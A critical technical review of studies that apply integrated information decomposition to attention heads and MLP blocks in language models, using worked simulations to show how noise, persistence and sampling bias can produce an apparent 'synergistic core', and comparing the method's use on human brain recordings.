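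The main difference from the January study is the score. Zhang and colleagues subtract a head's average persistent redundancy from its average persistent synergy before ranking the heads, so a positive score means that average synergy is greater than average redundancy. In the toy model all six scores would be negative, from −0.04 for head 2a to −0.32 for head 3b, so the middle layer would be the least redundant but not synergistic. Even a positive score does not establish integration, because under MMI two unrelated but individually predictable series have high persistent synergy.

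Subtracting before ranking also gives more weight to whichever quantity varies more. In the toy model, redundancy ranges over 0.25 nats and synergy over 0.05. Ordering the heads by raw difference gives the same order as ranking them from least to most redundant, so the synergy values have no effect on it. Ranking first would give both quantities equal weight. The two groups' scores can therefore disagree about individual heads, but both show something like the layer pattern, which supports it.

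Qwen3-8B has the clearest profile in the second study. The first version of the paper divides the model into early layers (0 to 10), middle layers (11 to 23) and late layers (24 to 34), and describes a clear boundary between them. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, which make up a little over a third of the model's depth.

In the revision's appendix, the other four models look less tidy:

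- **Qwen3-4B** has its high-scoring region in the early-to-middle layers, off centre.
- **Qwen3-14B** has a broader region, also from early to middle depth.
- **Llama-3.1-8B** has high- and low-scoring heads interleaved across its intermediate layers, with no single band.
- **Gemma3-12B** has a broad and noisy profile whose high-scoring region is hard to delimit.

Zhang and colleagues offer a separate explanation for each model. They suggest, for example, that Qwen3-4B must start transforming its representations earlier because it has fewer layers. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers, so depth cannot explain why one peaks earlier. They attribute the wide region in Qwen3-14B to its greater depth, although it has only four more layers. For Llama and Gemma, they cite differences in architecture and training. They proposed these explanations after obtaining the results, and none can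 be used to predict where the peak would lie in a model not yet measured.

They also state the shared pattern more weakly than in the first version, now requiring the high-scoring heads to lie away from the outermost layers rather than in the centre. If "outermost" means just the first and last layers, a peak placed at random in a 36-layer model would meet this condition 94% of the time. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had fixed a range of depths in advance and counted how many models peaked inside it.

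The January curves may look smoother partly because the two groups present their data differently. A layer average hides interleaving within the layer. In the toy model, layer 3 contains one head with a rank difference of 1 and another with −3, but the profile shows only −1. The groups also used different model sizes, prompts and scores, and ten mathematics questions provide less averaging than 60 varied prompts. Finding out which of these differences matters would require scoring one model both ways on the same recordings.

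A check with a different measure would also help. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models. It uses Harsanyi dividends, which come from game theory and measure what a group contributes beyond its smaller subgroups. For pairs, the dividend here equals mutual information, so it cannot be negative and cannot reveal pairwise synergy. For groups of three, every dividend was negative, which the paper interprets as redundancy. In GPT-2, pairs scored about 5.4 to 6.2, and one group of three scored about −5.4.

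This is weak support for a redundant early periphery, because the analysis includes no comparison with middle layers and its numbers look suspicious. All pairs in BERT scored almost exactly 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500. An estimator that counts distinct outcomes would return this value for any two heads if it received 500 samples that all differed, because each head's value would then identify the other's. The GPT-2 values fit the same explanation if one head in the group had a few repeated values. If the analysis did use 500 samples, the apparent redundancy may mostly reflect the sample size.

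### MLP blocks

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues leave MLP blocks to future work, though they note that these blocks hold a large share of the parameters and may store factual knowledge. In the models with ordinary MLP blocks, the synergistic core they identify therefore includes only attention heads.

Zhang and colleagues scored the MLP block in each layer by recording the norm of its output at every token and applying ΦID to pairs of layers. They then repeated the analysis using the norm of the sum of each layer's attention and MLP outputs.

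| Model | MLP output only | Attention and MLP output combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Gradual change with depth, most redundant early on | High scores more concentrated at intermediate depth |
| Qwen3-14B | High scores spread over a wide interior range | Interior layers more distinct from the outer ones |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong variation between nearby layers | Intermediate layers score higher, but the curve still oscillates |
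| Gemma3-12B | Scores fluctuate across depth | An interior region is visible but not smooth |

The MLP-only profiles are weaker evidence for a core. In Qwen3-4B, the clearest example, synergy becomes gradually more prominent with depth instead of forming a distinct middle band. The combined profile is sharper, from which Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention and MLP blocks transform information together, with attention selecting what the MLP blocks process.

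A simpler explanation is that attention has the sharper profile, and adding its output to the MLP output makes the combined profile look more like attention's. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would need a layer-by-layer profile of attention output alone, but they recorded only single heads, MLP blocks and the combined output.

The length of a combined output also depends on the angle between its parts. If $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output, then

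$$\lVert a+m\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert m\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot m.$$

Two vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite. The combined series can therefore vary from token to token even when neither part changes in size. This variation contains information about how the two outputs relate that is absent from the MLP-only series, so the profiles with and without attention measure different things.

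The layer-level curves also average over far fewer pairs than the head-level curves. Qwen3-8B's 36 layers form 630 pairs, while its 1,152 heads form 662,976. Some of the irregularity in the layer-level curves may therefore be noise that the head-level averages smooth out.

### Individual neurons

No published study appears to have applied ΦID to individual neurons in a language model. One obstacle is the number of pairs of neurons. Even in the original transformer, each layer has 2,048 neurons, which form about 2.1 million pairs, and layers in current models have several times as many neurons.

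The nearest work on neurons in language models uses the word "synergy" for something else. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, looked for groups of cooperating neurons in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models that they had fine-tuned to score how relevant a document is to a search query. They used two measures. The first multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by a factor that is largest when the neurons write in unrelated directions to the residual stream. The second compares the effect of removing both neurons with the effects of removing each one separately, where "removing" means resetting a neuron's weights to their values before fine-tuning. If $\ell$ is the model's score, and subscripts mark the neurons removed, the second measure is the average of

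$$-\left(\ell_{-ij} - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell\right).$$

The formula is positive when removing both neurons lowers the score by more than the two separate removals combined. If two neurons are backups for each other, removing either one leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. The formula then gives −(0 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 1, which Chowdhury and colleagues would label synergy. If both neurons are needed, removing either or both lowers the score to 0. The formula then gives −(0 − 0 − 0 + 1) = −1, which they would label redundancy. In information decomposition, the labels would be reversed.

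Their first measure has a similar bias. Two neurons with identical activations and unrelated output directions get the highest possible score, although their activation series would show only redundancy under ΦID.

The groups the study found still matter, since removing them reduced performance on unfamiliar data three to five times as much as removing groups found by ordinary clustering. But the result is not evidence for or against a synergistic core. The study also covers only layers 7 to 14, so it would not give a full layer profile under any definition.

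In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia applied O-information to groups of neurons in a network trained for classification. They found mostly redundancy in the first layer and suggest that its neurons share general features, such as edges in an image. This fits a redundant input stage, but it does not show whether the last layers of a language model should be redundant too.

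The other, *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), applies ΦID to neuron activations in reinforcement-learning agents. It does not score individual neurons either. It appears to split the neurons into two halves and use the average activity of each half as one of the two components. Its measure, causal emergence, adds persistent synergy to the synergistic information that becomes available from single components at the next step. The paper reports that this total predicts the agents' final reward. The neurons in each layer of a language model could be split similarly, but this would reveal little about which neurons were responsible for the synergy.

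### Easy and hard questions

If the core is where a model combines information, harder tasks might make it more pronounced. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues claimed such an effect after comparing two sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, whose questions simple word-matching methods had failed to answer. In a two-dimensional map of heads, synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together for ARC Easy but formed two separate clusters for ARC Challenge. The researchers described this separation as a "physical phase transition".

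In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change as some quantity, such as temperature, passes a critical value. Results from only two sets of questions cannot show a phase transition, because a gradual change would look the same as an abrupt one. A convincing test would use many levels of difficulty and measure how far apart the two groups of heads were at each level. The paper provides one map per question set, and readers have to judge the separation by eye. The two sets may also differ in vocabulary or response length, which could change the activation series without a change in the model's reasoning.

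Zhang and colleagues suggested that the difference arises because a model saves energy on easy tasks by not forming specialised layers. This does not match how a transformer works, because its weights stay fixed while it answers questions and every token passes through every layer, however easy the question is. A harder question may use more energy because the response is longer, but the model cannot switch to a lower-energy arrangement of layers for an easier one.

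The January study also counts against the claim. Its prompts include "Why do people wear sunglasses?" and several corrections of one-line sentences, yet the profiles averaged over all its prompts still form an inverted U. Separate profiles for the six categories would be a better comparison, because the harder categories could in principle produce the whole pattern.

The revised paper omits the ARC comparison from its main text, dataset table and references. It also replaces the first version's labels of "abstract" and "memory" heads with composition and preservation scores. Without the ARC comparison, nobody has yet shown whether a model's layer profile changes in strength or shape as its task gets harder.

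### Before and after training

The best observational test is to check whether the pattern exists before a model has learned anything. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used Pythia-1B, whose developers released snapshots, or checkpoints, from throughout training. The architecture is the same at every checkpoint, so if it produced the inverted U by itself, the pattern should already appear at the start.

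At the earliest checkpoints, the profile looks random. An inverted U then gradually appears, stabilizes and reaches its full form in the final model. The paper does not give the training steps at which this happens, so the pattern could form in the first few percent of training or over most of it.

This rules out architecture as the sole cause of the inverted U, at least in Pythia-1B. The untrained network has the same layers, heads and residual stream, and the researchers analyse it with the same formula, so the formula alone can't produce the curve either. Training must change something that the measure detects.

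Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the core may be "a marker of learned competence or intelligence". They reason that if the pattern reflects learned integration, it should strengthen as the model's performance improves. But they do not report Pythia's performance at the checkpoints, so their results show that the pattern develops during training but not that it follows competence. Many other things change over the same period. For example, the weights grow, and attention heads learn to focus on particular tokens, which directly affects the norms in the recordings.

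In the main procedure, each model responds to the prompts in its own words. If the researchers did the same with Pythia, the early checkpoints would have produced nearly random or repeated tokens, while the later ones wrote sentences. Part of the change in the profile could then come from the text rather than the network. Giving every checkpoint the same fixed passages would remove this difference, although an untrained network would still respond to them very differently from a trained one.

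The published curves show normalised ranks, so they show how the relative order of layers changes but not whether total synergy rises, falls or stays the same as the inverted U forms. The evidence also comes from a single 16-layer model. According to the paper's abstract, the pattern is absent in randomly initialised networks, and Riedl and Rosas repeat this as a general finding, but the paper's only relevant results are from the Pythia checkpoints.

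A more informative comparison would be with a model of the same architecture trained on text with its words in random order. Its weights would change a great deal and it could learn which words are common, but it could learn little about grammar or reasoning. If it also developed an inverted U, the pattern would be a general consequence of training a deep transformer to predict tokens. If it did not, the case for a link with competence would be much stronger, though ordinary text might still just make the output sizes of middle-layer heads more predictable from one token to the next.

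## Simulation: what else can raise a synergy score

Simulations can help identify which changes during training produce the inverted U, because the researcher builds the system and so knows its structure. They show that a synergy score can rise for reasons unrelated to how two components combine information, such as less noise or steadier outputs.

### The same system with more noise

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, start with two Gaussian sources, $X$ and $Y$. Each has a variance of 20, and their covariance is 10. The target is

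$$T = 0.5X + 0.5Y + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $g$. Raising $g$ makes the target harder to predict but does not change how the sources combine.

The noise-free part of $T$ has a variance of 15, so the total variance is $15+g$. Someone who knows both sources is left with a variance of $g$, and someone who knows only one is left with $3.75+g$. Gaussian mutual information is half the logarithm of the variance before learning the sources divided by the variance after, so

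$$I(X,Y;T)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{15+g}{g}, \qquad I(X;T)=I(Y;T)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{15+g}{3.75+g}.$$

The two sources are equally informative, so under MMI there is no unique information. Redundancy equals $I(X;T)$, and synergy is the rest of the total, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{3.75+g}{g}$.

| Noise variance $g$ | Total (nats) | Redundancy (nats) | Synergy (nats) | Synergy as share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
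| 1 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 1.875 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.018 | 26% |

The system counts as mostly synergistic when the noise variance is below 1.875 and as mostly redundant when it is above. Dividing synergy by the total does not solve the problem, because its share also changes with the noise. As the noise approaches zero, synergy grows without limit because the two sources together predict the target more and more exactly. Redundancy can't exceed 0.69 nats, because one source alone always leaves at least 3.75 of the target's variance unexplained.

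The reversal also remains under any other redundancy rule. In any PID, synergy minus redundancy equals the joint information minus the sum of the two single-source informations, so the crossing is at 1.875 under every rule. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) discusses a rule under which synergy and redundancy cannot both be nonzero. Applied to this system, it gives 0.17 nats of synergy and no redundancy at $g=1$, but 0.03 nats of redundancy and no synergy at $g=100$.

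### Comparing a system with random ones

To see how common this behaviour is, Liardi and colleagues generated 10,000 random Gaussian systems with 1 nat of total information and 10,000 with 3 nats, adjusting the noise in each system to reach the chosen total. Most of the 1-nat systems contained mainly unique information, and high synergy was fairly rare, but synergy dominated at 3 nats. A highly predictable system is therefore likely to look synergistic even if its structure is arbitrary.

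Their remedy is a normalisation method called Null Models for Information Theory (NuMIT), which compares a system only with random systems that have the same total information:

1. Calculate the total information in the system of interest and decompose it.
2. Generate a random system of the same kind. In the Gaussian case, this means drawing random weights and covariances, then adjusting the noise until the total matches.
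3. Decompose the random system, and repeat many times.
4. Express each part of the original decomposition as a quantile. A normalised synergy of 0.9 means that the system has more synergy than 90% of the random systems.

In the noise example, the normalised values stay roughly constant as $g$ goes from 1 to 100. The method also performed well in a test where one source had almost no direct influence on the target, so redundancy came only from the correlation between the sources. As Liardi and colleagues raised that correlation, normalised redundancy rose almost in proportion, whereas redundancy as a share of the total rose slowly until the correlation passed about 0.7, then sharply.

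A quantile depends on which random systems the researcher chooses for comparison. Liardi and colleagues recommend systems that resemble the data, and report that their own results changed little under different settings. The method can also be unreliable when a raw value is close to zero. In the paper's preprint, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) tried another decomposition rule on the noise example, and normalised synergy dropped abruptly when raw synergy reached zero.

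### A test on brain recordings

Liardi and colleagues then applied NuMIT to magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. The volunteers had taken ketamine (19 people), LSD (15) or psilocybin (14), and each also had a placebo session. For every person and session, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of ten brain regions and split each set into two groups of five. The sources were the current activity of the two groups, and the target was the next state of all ten regions.

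Under all three drugs, raw synergy, redundancy and unique information were lower than under placebo because total information was lower. After normalisation, synergy was higher than under placebo and redundancy was lower, so the drugged brain had more synergy than expected from its total information. Raw and normalised synergy scores can therefore change in opposite directions in real recordings as well as in constructed examples.

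The researchers also checked whether normalisation made two redundancy rules, MMI and CCS (common change in surprisal), agree better. They calculated each person's change from placebo to drug under both rules, then correlated the two sets of changes.

| Drug | Synergy, share of total | Synergy, NuMIT | Redundancy, share of total | Redundancy, NuMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSD | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
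| Ketamine | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Psilocybin | −0.44 | 0.79 | −0.15 | 0.76 |
| All, pooled model | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.18 |

The single-drug groups are small, and for synergy only the psilocybin improvement was statistically significant. The published paper therefore relies on a pooled model, which the preprint did not include. In that model the improvement is significant for both synergy and redundancy, but the resulting correlations are weak. The preprint also compared MMI with a third rule, and for psilocybin the correlation fell slightly after normalisation, from 0.63 to 0.58. NuMIT probably makes different rules agree more often, but it does not show which one to use.

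### Steady heads can look synergistic

The size of the noise matters less in a recording over time than in the first example. Suppose a head's next output norm is a fraction of its current norm plus random noise. Doubling the noise doubles the fluctuations of the whole series, so the correlation between one step and the next stays the same. Total information depends on persistence, or how strongly each value carries over to the next. Liardi and colleagues therefore adjust the persistence of their random systems, rather than the noise, when they apply NuMIT to time series.

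Standardising each activation series, as Zhang and colleagues do, leaves a steady head as predictable as before.

Persistence matters because MMI can count a head's information about its own next value (its self-prediction) as persistent synergy, as in the earlier example of two unrelated series. If one of two unrelated heads is steadier than the other, their persistent synergy is twice the smaller self-prediction.

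This is enough to produce an inverted U in a model whose heads never interact. For example, suppose a model has three layers of two heads each, and all six heads are statistically independent. The correlation between a head's current and next value is 0.6 in the middle layer and 0.3 in the outer two. The pair of middle heads then has a synergy score of 0.45 nats, and every other pair scores 0.09. Averaged over all partners, a middle head scores 0.16 nats and an outer head 0.09, so the middle layer appears to be the most synergistic.

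Three simulated pairs show how little the score reveals about the relationship between two heads:

| Pair | Total (nats) | Persistent synergy (nats) | Persistent redundancy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated heads, each following its own slow signal | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Heads that each follow the other's previous value | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Heads that both follow one shared slow signal | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

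In the first and third pairs, half of each head's variance comes from a signal that barely changes between tokens, and the other half from noise drawn anew at each token. In the second pair, each head has a correlation of 0.5 with the other's previous value and none with its own. The second pair's score comes entirely from interaction between the heads, yet it is identical to the score of the first pair, whose heads don't interact.

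The table also suggests a more mundane explanation of the published profiles. Heads in early and late layers might score as redundant because their norms follow a common signal, such as some property of the current token. Middle-layer heads might score as synergistic because their norms change slowly and independently of one another. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier findings that early layers assemble tokens into larger units and late layers convert the result back into tokens, so outputs in those layers might plausibly vary with each token while outputs in the middle change more slowly. This is a conjecture, because neither group has published the persistence of its heads by layer.

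The Pythia checkpoints do not rule this explanation out, because training could also change how persistent each head's output is. Plotting persistence against depth at each checkpoint would be an easy first test. If persistence were flat across layers, the explanation would be much less plausible.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Neither language-model group describes a normalised profile or a shuffled control in its methods. According to Riedl and Rosas, a closely related experiment, in which groups of ten agents guessed numbers, corrected for sampling bias and controlled for autocorrelation (the correlation of a series with its own past). They mention no such checks for the language-model study. Rosas and Mediano co-authored both the NuMIT paper and the January study.

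Nobody appears to have extended NuMIT to ΦID, which is a practical obstacle. Liardi and colleagues list the extension as future work in the published version of their paper. In the closest application, *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality*, Rajpal, Stefens and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. They classified each neuron as active or quiet at every time step and measured what a pair's current state revealed about its next one. They compared each pair with simulated pairs that had the same lagged mutual information. Redundancy was stronger overall, but when the mice saw moving patterns, synergy between distant neurons increased more than redundancy did.

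Rajpal and colleagues used ordinary PID with the pair's joint next state as a single target, so their synergy differs from persistent synergy. But their design would also work for attention heads. The random systems depend only on the total information, so a researcher could simulate them once for a range of totals and reuse the results for every pair of heads. This would show whether the middle layers still stand out among pairs that are equally predictable.

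NuMIT alone would not be enough. The three simulated pairs above have almost the same total information, so the method would compare them with almost the same random systems. The unrelated heads would still get the same normalised synergy as the heads that follow each other.

A time-shift control would separate those two cases. The researcher moves one head's series forward by, say, 50 tokens, wraps the end around to the beginning, and scores the pair again. Each series keeps nearly all of its persistence, but the two no longer line up. In the simulations, the unrelated pair would keep its score of 0.29 nats, while the pair whose heads follow each other would drop to about zero. If the inverted U in a real model remained after the shift, it would have to come from properties of the individual heads, while its disappearance would make the case for real interactions much stronger.

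Shuffling the order of the tokens separately for each head is a weaker control. It destroys each head's persistence as well as any link between the heads, so it shows only how large a score pure noise produces. If a profile disappears after this shuffling, it could still have come entirely from persistent but unrelated heads.

### Short recordings inflate the scores

In a short recording, even unrelated series correlate slightly by chance. Positive and negative correlations would average out across recordings, but both increase the estimate of mutual information, which is never negative. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) simulates a system whose true mutual information is zero 5,000 times and reports an average estimate above zero.

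For Gaussian variables, the expected excess is roughly

$$\frac{pq}{2N}\ \text{nats},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of variables on the two sides and $N$ is the number of independent samples. A 100-token response provides 99 transitions from one token to the next. The excess is then about 0.005 nats for one head now and one head next, and about 0.02 nats for a pair now and a pair next. Carrying these errors through the MMI calculation for two series of pure noise gives about 0.003 nats of persistent synergy and 0.0006 nats of persistent redundancy. Averaging over 60 prompts makes the estimates more stable, but it does not remove the excess.

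Sampling bias is much larger in analyses with many variables. *Gaussian BROJA Partial Information Decomposition in Closed Form* (2026) tested a different decomposition on recordings from the human visual cortex. For one area in the left hemisphere, correcting for the bias reduced mean total information from 242.2 to 115.1 bits and mean synergy from 73.4 to 23.6 bits. Tests on shuffled data confirmed that the bias was especially large for synergy. The correction can make parts of the decomposition negative, so *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) limits its corrected estimates to prevent this.

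Adding the same excess to every head's score doesn't change how the heads rank, so it cannot create a layer profile. All heads in a response have the same number of transitions, so heads that are otherwise alike get about the same excess.

This reasoning fails when some series are more persistent than others, because successive values of a persistent series are not independent samples. Consider two unrelated series that each have a correlation of 0.8 with their previous value, fading geometrically over longer gaps. Chance correlations between them have about 4.6 times the usual variance, so 99 transitions are equivalent to only about 22 independent ones. The excess for a single link between them rises from 0.005 to about 0.023 nats. If middle-layer heads were more persistent, they would have more sampling bias.

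Self-prediction is still the greater concern. Longer responses would reduce the sampling bias, but even with an infinitely long recording, self-prediction would give the same two unrelated series about 1.02 nats of persistent synergy under MMI.

### What the norm leaves out

The L2 norm creates a separate problem by discarding the direction of a head's output. Suppose a head outputs (5, 0) when the subject of a sentence is singular and (0, 5) when it is plural. Its norm is always 5, so the series of norms contains no information about the distinction, even if later heads depend on it.

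Measuring only the norm can therefore hide real integration or create the appearance of it. Two heads might jointly encode a fact in the directions of their outputs and still have a synergy score of zero. A head's norm could also change smoothly from token to token while the content of its output changed completely, and the score would reflect only the norm's smooth change.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limit but defend the norm as effective for finding large-scale patterns. This defence is incomplete because norms can produce a large-scale pattern without any interaction between heads, as in the six-head model above.

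Recording more of each output would help, but it would require much more data. If a researcher kept five numbers per head instead of only the norm, each pair of heads would have ten variables at the current step and ten at the next. With 99 transitions, the expected excess in the joint term would be about 0.5 nats, 25 times as much as with norms. Reducing it to 0.02 nats would take about 2,500 independent transitions.

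## Comparison with recordings of the human brain

The method used to calculate the synergy scores comes from neuroscience. Several researchers on the January study had already used it on brain scans, and they call language models brain-like because the two analyses gave similar results.

### The synergistic core in the brain

*A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) analysed functional MRI scans of 100 young adults. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. The volunteers lay in the scanner for about 15 minutes without doing a task, while it took an image every 0.72 seconds.

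The researchers divided each brain into 232 regions, which form 26,796 pairs, and calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair. They then gave each region a synergy-redundancy rank, as Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues later did for attention heads.

Redundancy dominated in the areas that control movement, in most visual areas and in the salience network, which includes the insula. Synergy dominated in association cortex, which combines information from many sources. It was especially prominent in the default mode network and in the frontoparietal network, which is involved in executive control.

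To relate this map to mental functions, Luppi and colleagues used NeuroSynth, which combines thousands of published brain-imaging studies to show which areas are associated with which functions. Across the 24 terms they tested, high-redundancy regions matched terms such as vision, hearing and motion, while high-synergy regions matched social cognition, memory and cognitive control. This comparison only matches locations. Because the volunteers were resting, they did not measure whether synergy rises when someone solves a problem.

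An early preprint of the study described synergistic interactions as "the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition". In *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2020) called this a bold claim. The abstract of the published paper makes the more cautious claim that these interactions support complex cognition.

The researchers also found that synergy made up a larger share of total information in humans than in macaques, while the share of redundancy was the same in both species. The species differed most clearly in the prefrontal cortex, which was among the most synergy-dominated areas in humans but had more redundancy than synergy in macaques. As the noise example showed, a system's synergy share can change with its predictability alone, so a difference in recording quality between the species could contribute to the result.

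The brain study has a control that the language-model studies lack. Luppi and colleagues phase-randomised each region's time series, which preserves its persistence but removes its correlations with other regions. The time-shift control would do much the same for attention heads. Synergy ranks computed from the randomised series did not reproduce the links with brain organisation, and neither did random ranks with the same negative correlation with redundancy as the real ones. Neither persistence within regions nor the correlation with redundancy is therefore enough on its own to explain the brain pattern.

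Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Brain Synergy Dysfunction in Schizophrenia*, applied ΦID to scans of 540 people without schizophrenia from six Chinese hospitals. They again found above-average synergy in the default mode and frontoparietal networks and below-average synergy in the network that controls movement. Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, report that a separate group also found a synergistic architecture using a decomposition based on entropy. The brain pattern has thus appeared under a different measure, but nobody has yet reported such a test for attention heads.

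### Synergy and loss of consciousness

In their 2024 study, Luppi and colleagues asked whether the synergistic core could be the brain's global workspace. In global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central network integrates it and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Luppi and colleagues looked for two kinds of region within the core. "Gateways" have synergistic links to many different brain networks, and "broadcasters" have redundant links to many networks. The gateways were mostly in the default mode network and the broadcasters mostly in the executive control network.

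The researchers then examined 15 volunteers before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol, and 22 patients with chronic disorders of consciousness caused by severe brain injury. In both groups, loss of consciousness coincided with less integration within the workspace, and integration returned when the volunteers woke up.

In the final round of the published reviews of *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness*, one reviewer called the results compelling and asked mostly for label corrections and a missing description of the recovery period. The authors added that volunteers became responsive about 11 minutes after the propofol stopped. Loss of consciousness does not lower integration everywhere. The authors confirmed that many regions had more integrated information under anaesthesia than during recovery, and that only the decreases were consistent across all three comparisons.

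The terms "gateway" and "broadcaster" also have a more basic limit, which came up in the same exchange. They imply that information flows in a particular direction, but the researchers identified these regions from undirected links. The researchers replied that they looked forward to a version of the model that includes direction, especially with recordings that have finer time resolution.

*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 15 humans, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. Anaesthesia reduced average integrated information in all four species, except in mice given a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane. Integrated information rose again in macaques that woke up when electrodes stimulated the central thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, while the anaesthetic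 was still flowing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the brain's state directly instead of waiting for the drug to wear off.

The measure in the 2026 study differs from persistent synergy. It is the pair's total information about its next state, minus what each component predicts about itself, plus persistent redundancy, which the subtraction would otherwise remove twice:

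$$\Phi_R = I(A,B;A',B') - I(A;A') - I(B;B') + (\text{Red}\to\text{Red})$$

For the three simulated pairs described earlier, $\Phi_R$ under MMI is 0 nats for the unrelated heads, 0.29 for the heads that follow each other and 0.15 for the heads that share a slow signal. Unlike persistent synergy, $\Phi_R$ does not make two steady but unrelated components look integrated. A common driver can still raise it, so a fall under anaesthesia could partly reflect weaker shared signals. Neither language-model group has published a layer profile of $\Phi_R$, though the ΦID calculation already produces the quantities needed for one.

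### Efficient and modular networks

Both language-model groups also compared the shape of the networks that the pairwise scores form. Each head is a node, and each pair's score is the weight of the link between its two heads. The synergy and redundancy networks contain the same heads and differ only in their weights.

Global efficiency measures how easily a network connects its nodes. The length of a link is 1 divided by its weight, so strong links are short. For each pair of nodes, the researcher finds the shortest path $\ell_{ij}$ and takes its inverse, then averages over all $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs:

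$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\ell_{ij}}$$

Modularity measures how clearly a network splits into groups. It is the share of total link weight that falls within groups, minus the share expected if the same nodes were linked at random. An algorithm searches for the grouping that gives the highest value.

Three networks have four nodes each. In the first, the nodes form two pairs, with a link of weight 1 within each pair and links of weight 0.1 between the pairs.

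| Network | Average weight | Global efficiency | Modularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two tight pairs, weakly linked | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Six equal links of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Six equal links of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first network, 83% of the weight lies within the two pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so modularity is 0.33. The second network has a very different shape but the same efficiency. Doubling every weight doubles efficiency but does not change modularity, so two networks can differ in efficiency only because one has larger weights.

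Luppi and colleagues found that, in the human brain, the synergy network has higher efficiency and the redundancy network has higher modularity. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported the same two differences in every language model they examined, as did Zhang and colleagues in the first version of their paper. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues say that the results "align precisely" with those from the brain.

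The 2022 paper attributes the brain's higher synergistic efficiency to the strength of the synergistic links. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use the synergy and redundancy values directly as weights, so the efficiency result may show little more than that persistent synergy is usually larger than redundancy.

A system without any interaction can produce both differences. Suppose four heads never influence one another. Each has a correlation of 0.5 with its own previous value. Heads 1 and 2 receive similar random fluctuations and have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, as do heads 3 and 4, but the two pairs are independent. Under MMI, each correlated pair has 0.17 nats of persistent synergy and 0.11 of persistent redundancy. Each uncorrelated pair has 0.29 nats of synergy and no redundancy. The networks then look like this:

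| Network | Global efficiency | Modularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synergy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0.04 | 0.50 |

In this system, the synergy and redundancy scores of every pair of heads add up to 0.29 nats. Correlation between two heads raises their redundancy and lowers their synergy by the same amount, so the clusters appear in the redundancy network, and the synergy network is strong and nearly uniform. Rescaling both networks to the same average weight would remove their difference in efficiency.

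The brain data partly fit this description. Luppi and colleagues found that pairs of regions with more strongly correlated activity tended to have more redundancy and less synergy. Their phase-randomised control does not rule out this explanation, because it removes the correlations that would produce the pattern. Their other control shows that the synergy ranks contain something beyond the redundancy ranks, but differences in persistence between regions could account for that. The network comparison therefore adds little evidence for a shared principle, since any system with clusters of correlated, fairly steady components could show the same result.

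### Testing the parallels

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe several similarities between brains and language models.

| Claimed parallel | In the brain | In language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Synergy dominates in association cortex, redundancy in sensory and motor areas | Synergy ranks highest in middle layers, redundancy in early and late layers |
| Network shape | Synergy network more efficient, redundancy network more modular | The same |
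| Origin | Preliminary evidence that synergy develops in infancy | The profile forms during training |
| Vulnerability | Integration falls with anaesthesia and brain injury | Disabling high-synergy heads does more damage |

**Position** is the most interesting of the four because the ranking method guarantees that some components will be labelled "synergistic" but does not determine where they will be.

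The two kinds of "middle" are different, though. A transformer's layers run in a fixed sequence from input to output, whereas *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* places association cortex at the top of a hierarchy, as far as possible from both sensory and motor cortex. A transformer would match this arrangement only if it were folded in half, with its first and last layers together at the bottom. Some brain areas also fit the scheme poorly. For example, the salience network is redundancy-dominated, although it is not simply an input or output system.

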